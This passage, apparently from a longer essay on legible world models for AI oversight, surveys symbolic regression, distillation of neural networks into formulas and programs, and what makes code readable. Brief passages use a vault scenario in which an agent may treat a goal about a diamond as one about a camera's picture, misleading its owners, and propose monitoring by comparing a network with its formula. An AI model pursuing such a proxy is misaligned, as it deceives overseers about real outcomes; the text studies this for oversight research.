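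Hand-picked terms, like those in TheoryCoder's handwritten layer, may even be an advantage for someone who wants a legible AI system, whether or not the brain works that way. But hand-picking terms works only where people already have adequate concepts. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether their approach would succeed in environments that match its built-in language less closely. Ahmed and colleagues moved from EMPA's language to Python to cover more domains. Python can express almost any theory, including those in terms no person would think of, so the choice of language no longer guarantees that the learner's concepts are human ones.

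## Equations discovered from data

Scientists have long written readable models of the world as equations. Symbolic regression automates part of that work by searching for a formula that fits a set of measurements. The computer searches for both the form of the formula and its coefficients, whereas in ordinary regression a person chooses the form and the computer finds only the coefficients.

The six planets known to Johannes Kepler illustrate the difference between fitting an equation of a chosen form and searching for the form as well. Let a be a planet's average distance from the sun, in multiples of Earth's distance, and P its orbital period in years. If we choose a straight line, ordinary regression gives P = 3.18a − 2.23, which predicts an impossible period of −1 year for Mercury. A search over forms can find P = a√a, Kepler's third law, which is accurate to about 0.1 per cent for all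 six planets. For Neptune, which astronomers discovered more than two centuries later, the law correctly gives a period of 165 years, whereas the straight line gives 93.

### Error against size

A long enough formula can fit any measurements, including the mistakes in them, so methods that discover equations weigh a formula's error against its size. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) presents PySR, a general-purpose open-source program that by default measures size by counting symbols. The formula *a*√*a* has four symbols, because it contains a multiplication, a square root and two instances of *a*.

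For the planets, P = a (size 1) is wrong by up to 68 per cent, and P = 1.04a (size 3) by up to 67 per cent. At size 4 the error drops to 0.1 per cent, and a larger formula would mostly fit the rounding in the data. The formulas with the lowest error for their size form the Pareto front, and a sudden drop in error like this one suggests where to stop.

A short formula can be harder to read than a longer one. Cranmer points out that the dilogarithm function looks ordinary to a particle physicist but very strange to someone who studies fluids. PySR therefore lets users define how a formula's size is measured.

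### How hard the search is

Kepler made about 40 failed attempts over four years before he found that Mars moves in an ellipse. A computer can test far more formulas, but the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with the number of operations in them. If formulas are built from two variables, one constant and addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, there are 25,920 with three operations. With ten, there are 16,796 ways to arrange the operations, 4¹⁰ ways to choose them and 3¹¹ ways to fill in the variables and constants, which multiply to about 3 × 10¹⁵ formulas. Testing them all at a million per second would take a century, although many are equivalent, just as x + y and y + x are.

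Virgolin and Pissis (2022), in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, proved that a fast method for finding the best formula for every dataset is unlikely to exist. Their proof uses the puzzle of whether an unlimited supply of coins with given values can pay an exact amount. With coins worth 6, 10 and 15, you can pay 31 by using one of each, but you can't pay 29. The same puzzle can be written as a table with a single row, in which x₁ = 6, x₂ = 10, x₃ = 15 and y = 31, with formulas limited to addition. The formula x₁ + x₂ + x₃ fits perfectly, but if y were 29, no formula would. A method that always found the best formula would therefore also solve every such coin puzzle. The coin puzzle is NP-complete, so a fast method for all its cases would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one in decades. They also show that the result still holds if formulas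 may include arbitrary constants.

*Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) objects that sums are too simple to represent the formulas people look for, and offers another proof. The first proof still stands, because one hard special case is enough to make the general problem hard. A more important limitation is that both proofs cover only the worst case. The second premise, that a search can find the program, only requires the search to succeed on the systems we care about, and those may have structure that makes the search easier.

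### Formulas that evolve

Genetic search imitates natural selection. Eureqa, which grew out of work by Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson, made it practical for noisy scientific data, but it is now a proprietary product that few scientists use. PySR represents each formula as a tree, with operations at the branching points and variables or constants at the ends, and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a few formulas at random from a population and pick a winner, usually the one with the best score.
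2. Copy the winner and change the copy. A mutation alters one part of the tree, for example by turning a × a into a × √a. A crossover exchanges branches between two formulas.
3. Put the new formula in place of the oldest one in the population. Replacing the oldest instead of the worst keeps the population from settling too early on one kind of formula.
4. After many such changes, simplify the formulas algebraically and tune their constants with a standard optimiser.

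PySR evolves several populations of formulas separately and occasionally exchanges formulas between them. It simplifies formulas only occasionally because a useless formula can be one change away from a useful one. For example, x·x − x·x would simplify to 0, but changing one x to y gives x·x − x·y.

Cranmer tested PySR and five other programs on nine laws that scientists had found from data, with up to an hour of computing per run. PySR recovered seven of the laws in all five runs. DSR, a neural method, recovered the same seven at least once, but only three of them every time. None of the programs found the Rydberg formula for the wavelengths of light from hydrogen or Planck's law of thermal radiation.

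Cranmer wrote both the test and the winning program. He counted a run as a success if the right law appeared anywhere on its Pareto front, the set of formulas offering the best trade-offs between accuracy and simplicity. He already knew which law to look for, but someone studying a new phenomenon would have to decide which of these formulas to believe.

Part of the difficulty may be that evolution selects partly right formulas by how well they fit the data. *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019) notes that if the true formula is a ratio, for example, its numerator and denominator may each fit badly alone and die out before they can combine. The search can also get stuck on a fairly accurate formula with the wrong form.

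### A few terms from a long list

Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, or SINDy, avoids searching through trees. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, assume that a system's rates of change are sums of a few simple terms. The user provides a library of candidate terms, and the method finds out which of them are needed:

Ẋ = Θ(X) Ξ

Each row of X is the state of the system at one moment, and the same row of Ẋ holds the rates of change at that moment. Θ(X) has one column for each candidate term, evaluated at every recorded state. Ξ contains the unknown coefficients, most of which should be zero.

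One of their examples is a damped oscillator, in which two quantities swing back and forth while the swings die away:

ẋ = −0.1x + 2y
ẏ = −2x − 0.1y

The 2 sets the speed of the swings and the 0.1 sets how quickly they fade. Suppose we don't know the first equation, our library contains only x, y and xy, and we have three slightly inaccurate measurements:

| x | y | xy | Measured ẋ |
|---|---|---|---|
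| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.12 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.90 |

Ordinary least squares gives ẋ = −0.12x + 1.99y + 0.03xy, which fits all three rows exactly. SINDy then deletes every term whose coefficient is below a cut-off in absolute value. A cut-off of 0.05 removes the xy term, and refitting the remaining terms gives ẋ = −0.11x + 2.00y, which is closer to the true equation. SINDy repeats the deletion and refitting until no more terms drop out. A cut-off of 0.15 would also have removed the damping term, −0.12x, and if the same happened in both equations, the model's swings would never fade.

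For each equation, Brunton and colleagues used a library of 21 polynomial terms in x and y, up to fifth order. They recovered ẋ = −0.1015x + 2.0027y and ẏ = −1.9990x − 0.0994y, and the other 38 coefficients came out as zero. These equations are a world model because they can predict the state a moment later. We multiply the rates by a short time and add the result to the current state. From x = 1 and y = 0, the recovered equations give rates of −0.1015 and −1.9990 (the true rates are −0.1 and −2), so after 0.01 units of time the state is about (0.999, −0.02).

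### When a term or a variable is missing

*Discovery of Nonlinear Multiscale Systems* (2018) states that SINDy can identify the right equations if the user has measured the right variables and the library contains the right terms. The method may not give a warning when either condition fails.

Suppose the true equation for a pendulum contains sin θ, where θ is its angle in radians, but the library of candidate terms contains only powers of θ. SINDy may find something close to θ − θ³/6. At an angle of 1, this gives 0.83 instead of 0.84, so a model fitted to moderate swings looks accurate. At an angle of 3, near the top of the circle, it gives −1.5 instead of 0.14, so the predicted force is about ten times too strong and in the wrong direction.

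A missing variable can cause bigger problems. If we record only x for the damped oscillator, then ẋ at x = 0 is sometimes 2 and sometimes −2, depending on the unrecorded y. A formula for ẋ that contains only x must give the same rate in both cases, so it cannot produce an oscillation. An experienced modeller would see the poor fit and look for a second variable.

Sometimes, however, another term stands in for the missing variable. When a fluid flows slowly past a cylinder, vortices peel off alternately from each side. Brunton and colleagues described the flow with three numbers: x and y, which track the repeating vortices, and z, which measures how far the average flow has shifted. Once the flow has settled, z is nearly equal to x² + y², so xz is indistinguishable from x³ + xy². Given only the settled flow, SINDy returned the wrong equations, with cubic terms and no z. When the data also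 covered the flow before it settled, SINDy found the right form, with nothing higher than quadratic terms. The faulty corridor program has the same problem because its data lack the runs that would expose its error.

### Splitting a problem into smaller ones

AI Feynman, the system of Udrescu and Tegmark, makes use of the fact that formulas in physics tend to have convenient properties. It first uses the units of measurement to reduce the number of variables, then tries polynomials and short formulas. If these fail, it trains a neural network on the data. The network is not the final model, but it can estimate the unknown function f at points where there are no measurements, which allows two tests:

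- **Symmetry.** If adding the same amount to two variables never changes the result, only their difference matters, and one variable can replace both. Similar tests look for sums, products and ratios.
- **Separability.** If f is a product of one part that depends only on x and another that depends only on y, then f(x, y) = f(x, c₂) × f(c₁, y) / f(c₁, c₂) for any fixed c₁ and c₂ at which f is not zero.

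For f = x²(y + 1) with both constants set to 1, the left side at x = 3 and y = 2 is 27, and the right side is 18 × 3 / 2, which is also 27. For f = x² + y with the same values, the two sides are 11 and 15, so that function fails the test.

Whenever a test succeeds, the system starts again on the resulting simpler problem. For Newton's law of gravitation, it began with nine variables (the gravitational constant, two masses and six coordinates). It used their units to reduce these to six, and then two symmetries to reduce them to four. It then split the function into two factors and solved each by polynomial fitting. Splitting a problem can greatly shrink the search. With an alphabet of 15 symbols, there are about 3 × 10¹⁶ strings of length 14, but two separate searches for strings of length 7 cover only about 340 million in total.

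AI Feynman solved all 100 equations that Udrescu and Tegmark took from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, compared with 71 for Eureqa. They had tuned their system on those equations, so its results on 20 harder ones that they set aside are better evidence. It solved 90 per cent of these and Eureqa solved 15 per cent. One of the two failures would have needed a search 100 times as long as the age of the universe, largely because the chosen units put a factor of 4π in the formula, and that factor took seven symbols to write. On another set of equations, made of rather arbitrary combinations of functions, the gap was smaller, with AI Feynman solving 67 per cent and Eureqa 49 per cent. This fits the idea that the method works because the laws of physics are unusually simple in structure.

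The tests also supplied physical constants as inputs, which made the task easier. Cranmer objects that scientists had to discover those constants along with the laws.

### Discovery or recall

A language model can propose formulas that make scientific sense instead of changing symbols at random. In *LLM-SR* (2024), it writes a Python function with blanks for the constants, an optimiser fills in the blanks, and the best-scoring functions go into the prompt for the next attempt. But language models are trained on physics textbooks, so they may recall a known equation instead of discovering it from the data. On the Feynman equations, LLM-SR often reached a low error in a single pass. Given only a description of the problem, the language model Mixtral also assigned these equations a much higher probability than newly designed ones.

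Recalling a law isn't a fault if all we want is a correct model of a pendulum. But it tells us little about how the method would do on a system that nobody has described. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, tried to separate the two with 239 problems of two kinds:

- **Transformed laws (111 problems).** These rearrange a Feynman equation to solve for a different variable. A problem based on gravitation might ask for the distance between two masses, given the force.
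- **Synthetic laws (128 problems).** These combine familiar terms with invented ones. In a problem about reaction rates, the usual −kA might appear with kA²/(1 + βA⁴), where A is a concentration. Two experts checked that the results were plausible.

Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer had the right form, ignoring the values of the constants. It agreed with human judges on about 95 per cent of a sample. LLM-SR with GPT-4o mini had the best score on the transformed laws, 31.5 per cent. On the synthetic laws, it got the right form for about 13.5 per cent of answers, averaged over all 128 problems. Language models given the description but no data solved at most 7.2 per cent of the transformed laws, partly because Shojaee and colleagues had removed problems that could be solved that way.

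A formula could also predict accurately but have the wrong form. On the synthetic problems about materials, LLM-SR's formulas came within 10 per cent of the true value at every test point in 88 per cent of cases, but had the right form in only 20 per cent. Someone who read an accurate formula with the wrong form as an explanation would be misled. The tested methods that found the right form more often also tended to predict better outside the range of the training data. An overseer could therefore test a formula on data from outside that range, if such data exist.

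The language models in that test were small and are now old, so current ones would presumably do better. But scores from different papers are hard to compare. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) tested several methods on the same benchmark, with GPT-5 as the judge, and reports that they found the right form of the equation less than 10% of the time. GPT-5 had tended to alter the constants in the correct equation and needed an extra instruction not to, so scores depend on the judge as well as the method. *A-SR* (2026) also acknowledges that a transformed equation can keep recognisable pieces of the original, so models may still benefit from recall on this benchmark.

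Some newer systems give the language model a smaller role. *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026) describes a system in which the model only steers PySR. On the Feynman equations, 95.8 per cent of its predictions were within 10 per cent of the true value, compared with 92.2 per cent for PySR alone and 89.2 per cent for LLM-SR. These gaps are small compared with the variation within each method, and recall of known equations may have helped both systems that used a language model. The difference in token use is clearer, with about 91,000 tokens for the steered search and 2.2 million for LLM-SR. *Think like a Scientist* (2026) criticises earlier methods for going almost directly from data to formula. In its approach, the language model first uses physics-based tools to look for structure, somewhat as AI Feynman does.

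In all these tests, the correct equations were already known, so somebody knew which variables to include. The flow past a cylinder is a harder case, since experts took nearly three decades to work out its equations. But Brunton and colleagues included the third variable, z, because those experts had already shown it was needed. Udrescu and Tegmark ended their paper by looking forward to the day when a computer would use symbolic regression to discover a useful and previously unknown physics formula.

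### Noise, dimensions and coordinates

SINDy needs rates of change, which people usually have to estimate from successive measurements. Suppose we measure x every 0.01 units of time, with a typical error of 0.001. The difference between two measurements divided by 0.01 then has a typical error of 0.14. For the damped oscillator, with x no larger than 1, this error is larger than the entire damping term. Smoothing the data first helps. *A toolkit for data-driven discovery of governing equations in high-noise regimes* (2021) describes another remedy, which is to average the equations over stretches of time instead of estimating rates at each moment. With moderate noise, Brunton and colleagues recovered the right terms in one example, but some coefficients were wrong by almost 8 per cent. With too much noise, the method picks the wrong terms.

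AI Feynman could still solve almost half of its 100 equations with 1 per cent noise in the data, but for the nine-variable law of gravitation it needed a million data points and tolerated only 0.001 per cent noise. *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version that typically withstands noise orders of magnitude larger.

The problem quickly becomes unmanageable as variables are added. A SINDy library of all polynomial terms up to fifth degree has 21 entries for two variables, 3,003 for ten and about 97 million for a hundred. Larger libraries can also cause errors. In a simple three-variable system, adding fourth- and fifth-degree terms prevented Brunton and colleagues from identifying the right equations, because combinations of the extra terms could approximate the true ones. The simulated flow past the cylinder had 292,500 variables, and they could handle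 it only because a standard statistical technique found a few patterns that accounted for most of the motion. Many systems can't be described by so few patterns.

Even with few variables, someone has to choose good ones. Seen from Earth, Mars sometimes appears to loop backwards across the sky, but measured from the sun it follows an ellipse. *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) concludes that automated symbolic regression still relies on experts to prepare the data, especially to choose the coordinates, and has trouble telling fundamental effects from noise and small disturbances. A neural network can learn the coordinates together with the equations, as in *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations* (2019), but people may not recognise what the new coordinates stand for. Cranmer and others have tried training a network on the high-dimensional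 data and then fitting formulas to the network.

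## Turning a trained network into a formula or program

Symbolic distillation replaces all or part of a trained neural network with a formula or program that imitates it. An engineer can train whichever network predicts best, then convert it into a readable form. If this always worked, the fourth premise would be easy to satisfy, because the readable model would perform as well as the original network.

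A formula's fidelity is how closely it reproduces the network's outputs. A formula with high fidelity can still be wrong about the world, because it copies the network's mistakes, and it can also misrepresent how the network works. Suppose a network's outputs always equal x² − y². The network might square both numbers and subtract, or multiply x + y by x − y. Both methods give the same outputs, so we would have to look at the network's intermediate values to find out which one it uses. A program that only reproduced the predictor's videos would therefore not be enough for the vault's owners.

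### Messages that turn out to be forces

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, extracted formulas from inside a network. They simulated groups of four or eight particles and trained a graph network to predict each particle's acceleration. In the network, a message function computes a message, which is a list of numbers, from one particle to another. The network adds up the messages each particle receives, and a node function turns the total into an acceleration. This resembles Newtonian mechanics, where acceleration depends on the sum of the forces, but the messages don't have to be forces.

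Symbolic regression can fit each of the two functions separately to the network's intermediate values, which makes the search for formulas feasible, much as splitting a problem does in AI Feynman. Eureqa found nothing meaningful when run directly on the raw data of six particles.

If a message has 100 numbers, the network can spread information about the force across all of them, so there may be no simple formula for any single number. Cranmer and colleagues therefore made the messages compact. One version of the network, the bottleneck, limited each message to as many numbers as the simulation had dimensions. Another kept all 100 but added a penalty on their size during training, which pushed the unneeded ones towards zero.

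There is a mathematical reason to expect forces in compact messages. If the network predicts accelerations perfectly for any number of particles, applying the node function to a sum of messages must give the same result as applying it to each message and adding the results. Only a linear function does this. A message with as many numbers as the force has components must therefore be the force itself, apart from a change of axes or scale. For particles joined by springs in two dimensions, symbolic regression found that one number in the message was approximately

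(0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)(1 − 1/r)

where Δx and Δy are the separations along each axis and r is the distance. The second factor is zero at r = 1, the resting length of the spring. The first mixes the two directions because the network had no reason to align its messages with the axes.

Symbolic regression recovered the force law in all eight test systems from the bottleneck network, in six from the network with a penalty, and in none from the network with unrestricted messages. All three networks predicted about equally well, with errors of 0.046, 0.045 and 0.047 on the two-dimensional springs. Recovering the force law therefore required building compact messages into the network before training.

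Cranmer and colleagues then tried a problem whose answer nobody knew. In a simulation of the universe with 215,854 clumps of dark matter, called halos, they predicted how much denser than average the matter at each halo is. Only one of the 100 numbers in each message carried information, and the search produced this formula:

δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ), with eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇)

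Here δᵢ is the excess density at halo i, Mᵢ is its mass, rᵢⱼ is its distance from halo j, and the Cs are fitted constants. The formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a handmade one. Since C₇ is about 20, near neighbours count about equally and distant ones hardly at all, which is almost a cut-off like the one in the handmade formula, which adds up the mass within a fixed distance. Cranmer and colleagues found other differences harder to explain and left them for later study, so even a short formula with familiar terms can be hard to understand.

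### Gravity from real orbits

*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to real observations, using 30 years of positions for 31 bodies: the sun, the planets and the larger moons. The network was not given the masses, so it learned one number per body and divided the sum of the body's messages by that number to get its acceleration. Symbolic regression on the messages then found Newton's law of gravitation.

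The formula predicted the orbits more accurately than the network it came from, whose predictions drifted off course after several months. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the average error in the masses fell from about 9.1 per cent to 1.6 per cent. The formula didn't match the network exactly, which helped here because the preference for short formulas removed some of the network's errors.

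However, much of Newton's theory was built into the network. It divided force by mass to get acceleration, which is his second law, and Lemos and colleagues also required the messages between two bodies to be equal and opposite, which is his third. They acknowledge that the method would not have worked without such assumptions. An engineer who doesn't know which quantities matter in a domain couldn't build them into the network in this way.

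### Python from recurrent networks

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, extracted programs instead of formulas. Their system, MIPS, works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a hidden state, a set of numbers that carries information forward. It has four steps:

1. Search for the smallest network that performs the task with 100 per cent accuracy.
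2. Simplify its weights with transformations that leave its behaviour unchanged, and round those that are almost whole numbers.
3. Group the hidden states into clusters and label each cluster with bits or whole numbers. The network then becomes a table that gives the next state for each state and input.
4. Find short formulas that reproduce the table, and put them into a Python loop.

In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which two bits can label. MIPS produced these two lines, where `c` and `d` are the next digits of the two numbers:

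```python
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b+c+d>1
```

The symbol `^` gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. To add 3 and 1, which are 011 and 001 in binary, the program starts from the right with `b` at 0. The first digits are 1 and 1, so it outputs 0 and sets `b` to 1. The next digits, 1 and 0, again give 0 and leave `b` at 1, and the last digits, 0 and 0, give 1. The result is 100, or 4. The variable `b` is the carry from school arithmetic, though readers have to work that out because the name doesn't indicate it. Michaud and colleagues also used a verification tool to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, which testing the network could not guarantee.

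MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote programs from examples, solved 30, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The tasks were simple, such as adding up the last few numbers in a list, and Michaud and colleagues excluded any that their networks could not learn perfectly. Extraction therefore failed on about half the tasks even though the networks were tiny and made no errors. Sometimes the clusters were too blurred, and a few wrong entries in the table were enough to prevent the search from finding a formula. Other networks stored information in continuous quantities and had no clusters to find.

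A table of states and transitions is a finite automaton, and researchers have other ways to extract one. In 2018, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav adapted an algorithm that tests whether a recurrent network accepts particular strings, builds an automaton from the results, and revises it when the automaton and network classify a string differently. Osbert Bastani and colleagues trained decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, to imitate agents trained by reinforcement learning. Such a tree can predict the agent's actions but not what happens next in the environment, so it is not a world model.

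Some methods explain only part of a network's behaviour. The review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) mentions using the "anchors" method to extract rules that explain a classifier. An anchor is a condition under which the classifier nearly always gives the same answer. It doesn't explain the classifier's answers in cases that don't meet the condition.

### Networks designed to be read

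Another approach is to restrict the network so that every part is readable from the start. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network consists only of sums and adjustable curves that each take one input. It can still represent multiplication, for example, because xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4, which needs only sums and squares. After training, a person can plot each curve and replace it with a familiar function if one fits. Transformer Programs are modified transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in which each component reads and writes separate variables. Software can convert the trained network into an equivalent Python program.

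A Transformer Program can be converted exactly, so the result is faithful to the trained network, and any performance lost to the restrictions is lost during training. The graph networks fall between the two approaches because their message functions are ordinary neural networks and only the messages passed between parts are compact.

Network size seriously limits symbolic distillation. MIPS's largest network had a hidden state of 81 numbers, and the dark-matter network had roughly 600,000 weights, judging by the sizes of its layers. Dreamer 4, the world model that learned Minecraft, has over 3,000 times as many weights as the dark-matter network. Nobody appears to have turned a whole network of that size into a formula or program.

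### Good predictions without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters and no built-in physics on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. They then fine-tuned it, with brief additional training, to predict the strength of the force on each planet, and used PySR to find a formula for its predictions.

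The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. On five samples of data, PySR returned five different nonsensical formulas, such as cos(cos(2.19m₁)). PySR found Newton's law every time when the answers came from a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search itself was capable of finding the law.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. But all five formulas describe the same fine-tuned network, so their disagreement may show only that no short formula fits its answers. The formulas also describe the network's outputs on a new task, not the computation it used to predict orbits. Predicting orbits well doesn't require a concept of gravitational force, since Kepler did it without one. A planet's mass also has almost no effect on its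 own orbit, so the transformer had little chance to learn the mass. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this with a second experiment on pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the formula was still wrong.

In a test that is easier to interpret, Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network, including a transformer, to predict the moves of an agent on a line of five cells, much like the corridor. The transformer's top prediction was always a legal move. They then gave each cell a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned each network on 100 labelled examples. A network that keeps track of the agent's position should give the same label to any two sequences of moves that end in the same cell. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48 and the best network scored 0.78.

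Networks that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello often got pieces wrong when they were then trained to output the board. Their incorrect boards often had the same legal moves as the true ones. Such a network may group positions by which moves they allow rather than by where the pieces are. A faithful program extracted from the network would reproduce this ontology mismatch.

### What an agent's choices reveal

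A network's choices may reveal a model of the world even when its internals are too hard to read. Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved a theorem to this effect in 2025 for agents that can pursue a very wide range of goals almost as well as possible, in an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem.

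In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose a lock opens with an unknown probability p, and the agent can lock it again after each success. We give the agent a goal it can achieve in either of two ways. It can press a red button and then have the lock open at most k times in 100 tries, or press a blue button and then have it open more than k times. A capable agent presses the button for the more likely outcome. If p is 0.8, it presses blue for every k up to 79 and red from 80 on, so we can estimate p as 80/100. The same method works for every transition probability in the environment.

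For deterministic agents, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the length of the longest goals the agent can handle and δ is how far it falls short of the best possible success rate, as a fraction. Each try adds two parts to the goal and the button adds one, so n is 201 here, and a perfect agent gives an error of at most 0.04. Cifuentes proves similar results for agents that choose at random and for environments that the agent sees only in part. He also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original proof required.

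The theorem guarantees that the agent contains the information, but not that anyone can read it. It yields a table of probabilities, with 24 × 4 × 24 = 2,304 entries even for the corridor, and doesn't show how the agent stores the information. The person asking must also supply the list of states. To learn whether a plan would keep the diamond safe, the vault's owners would have to give the agent a goal about the diamond. If the agent treated it as a goal about the camera's picture, the owners would learn only what the picture would show.

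### Replacing the network or keeping it

Once someone has extracted a formula, they can use it in place of the network, or keep the network and use the formula to explain it. Cranmer and colleagues ran a test with dark matter that shows the problem with each option. They trained the network and fitted the formula's constants without the densest 20 per cent of halos, then measured the average error on both groups:

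| | Halos used in training | Densest halos |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

Replacing the network with the formula raises the error by 28 per cent on halos like those in the training data, but lowers it by 37 per cent on the densest halos. For the solar system, the replacement did not raise the error. But gravity follows a short law, and accuracy could fall much more in a domain without one.

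If the network stays in use, it keeps its accuracy on familiar cases, but the formula may describe it badly on others. On the densest halos, the average errors of the network and the formula differ by 0.053, so their predictions must differ by at least that much on average. Someone who used the formula to predict the network's output would be misled on the cases left out of the training data.

More testing helps only up to a point, because random checks can miss the cases that matter to a planner, as with the battle game's missing tiebreak rule. An agent that plans with the network searches for actions with unusually good predicted results, and some of those predictions will be good only because the network is wrong.

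The owners of the vault could run both the network and the formula, and stop whenever the two disagree. This would catch some of the network's errors, but it would also block plans that depend on something the network has learned and the formula leaves out. The owners would then lose some of the accuracy they kept the network for.

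## What makes a program readable

A program that someone extracts from a network, or that a language model writes, helps an overseer only if the overseer can read it. "Readable" can mean at least four things, and a program may have some of these properties without the others:

- Anyone who knows the language can say what each line does to the variables.
- A person can simulate the program, which means working out its prediction by hand in a reasonable time.
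- The terms refer to what their names suggest, so that `door_open` is true exactly when the door is open.
- The whole program is small enough for one person to survey, including the ways its parts interact.

Some of these distinctions come from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, in which Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. He calls a model simulatable if a person can step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time, and he notes that this can depend on either the size of the model or the work needed for one prediction. For example, a full decision tree that asks 20 yes-or-no questions before each answer contains over a million questions. At five seconds per question, one prediction takes less than two minutes, but reading the whole tree takes about two months without a break.

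Lipton calls a model decomposable if each of its inputs, parameters and calculations has an intuitive explanation. An overseer needs more than an intuitive explanation, because it can be wrong. For example, vaccination may appear to raise the risk of flu in a simple model that leaves out age, presumably because old people are both more vulnerable and more often vaccinated. Lipton also asks whether we understand the training procedure well enough to know that it will work on new problems. A language model that writes world models fails this test, however clear its programs are. He concludes that no type of model is interpretable in itself, and that a long list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

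Even a short program can hide a large model. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, compared policies, the rules by which agents choose actions, by size and by the time needed to compute an action. They first wrote each policy out as plain arithmetic, because a call such as `policy.predict(s)` looks the same whether it uses five weights or five thousand. One of these policies drives a weak car out of a valley by comparing three sums, such as 0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575. You can compute its choice in a minute with a calculator, but it takes longer to notice that, near the bottom of the valley, it mostly pushes the car whichever way the car is already rolling.

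### Adding numbers in two ways

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours. The count returns to 0 when it reaches 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. This program does it directly:

```python
def add(a, b):
    return (a + b) % 113
```

This one gives the same answer for all 12,769 pairs of numbers:

```python
from math import cos, sin, pi

def add(a, b):
    scores = [0] * 113
    for k in (14, 35, 41, 42, 52):
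        w = 2 * pi * k / 113
        x = cos(w*a) * cos(w*b) - sin(w*a) * sin(w*b)
        y = sin(w*a) * cos(w*b) + cos(w*a) * sin(w*b)
        for c in range(113):
            scores[c] += x * cos(w*c) + y * sin(w*c)
    return scores.index(max(scores))
```

The longer program treats each number as an angle. The lines for `x` and `y` use trigonometry to add the angles of `a` and `b`, which gives a point on a circle. Going round a circle brings you back to the start, so the return to 0 needs no separate rule. The inner loop compares this point with the point for every possible answer `c`, and adds cos(w(a + b − c)) to that answer's score. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only if the angles match. For 100 + 20, the answer 7 scores 5, one for each value of `k`, while 8 scores about −2. A single value of `k` would also work in exact arithmetic, but the best wrong answer would score 0.9985,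 against 1 for the right answer.

A neural network learned to add this way, though nobody would choose to write addition like this. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on 30 per cent of the pairs and worked out its method from its weights in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The five values of `k` are frequencies taken from that network. Removing them from its computation made its answers no better than guesses, while removing the other frequencies instead slightly improved its performance.

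Both programs use plain syntax and fit on one screen, but the long one is much harder to check by hand. Checking a single answer takes over a thousand sines and cosines, compared with one addition and at most one subtraction for the short program. Even after doing this, a reader might not see why the method gives the right answer, because that requires the idea of rotation, which no name in the code suggests. The long program is still much easier to understand than the network, which has more than 200,000 weights, so turning a network into code can be useful even if the code is hard to read.

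How readable a model looks also depends on the terms people use to describe it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that a network that multiplies modulo a prime replaces each number with its discrete logarithm, the exponent to which a fixed base must be raised to give that number, and then adds the logarithms. Modulo 7 with base 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which is 1. Such networks had seemed to use a messier method than networks that add because they were studied with an analysis suited to addition.

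### A diagram without its labels

The terms in the addition programs refer only to numbers, but those in a world model have to refer to doors, diamonds and cameras. In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that this link to the world is just as hard to establish for causal diagrams and probabilistic models as it is for neural networks. His post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, makes roughly this argument:

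1. In a well-known diagram, the season affects both the rain and the sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery. The diagram looks clear because a person labelled its nodes.
2. The labels have no effect on what the model computes. We could replace them with random strings, or use the same diagram to describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.
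3. Interpreting a model means finding out what its internal quantities correspond to in the world. A fair test is therefore to remove the labels and try to recover their meanings.
4. This is the same task as finding out whether a neuron responds to trees, and we are no better at it with diagrams than with networks.

A commenter added that a learned diagram large enough to be interesting would have no labels, because nobody would have time to label a billion nodes. Wentworth suggests that we may be lucky that neural networks are winning, because nobody looks at unlabelled neurons and imagines that they understand them.

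We can try the test on the corridor program:

```python
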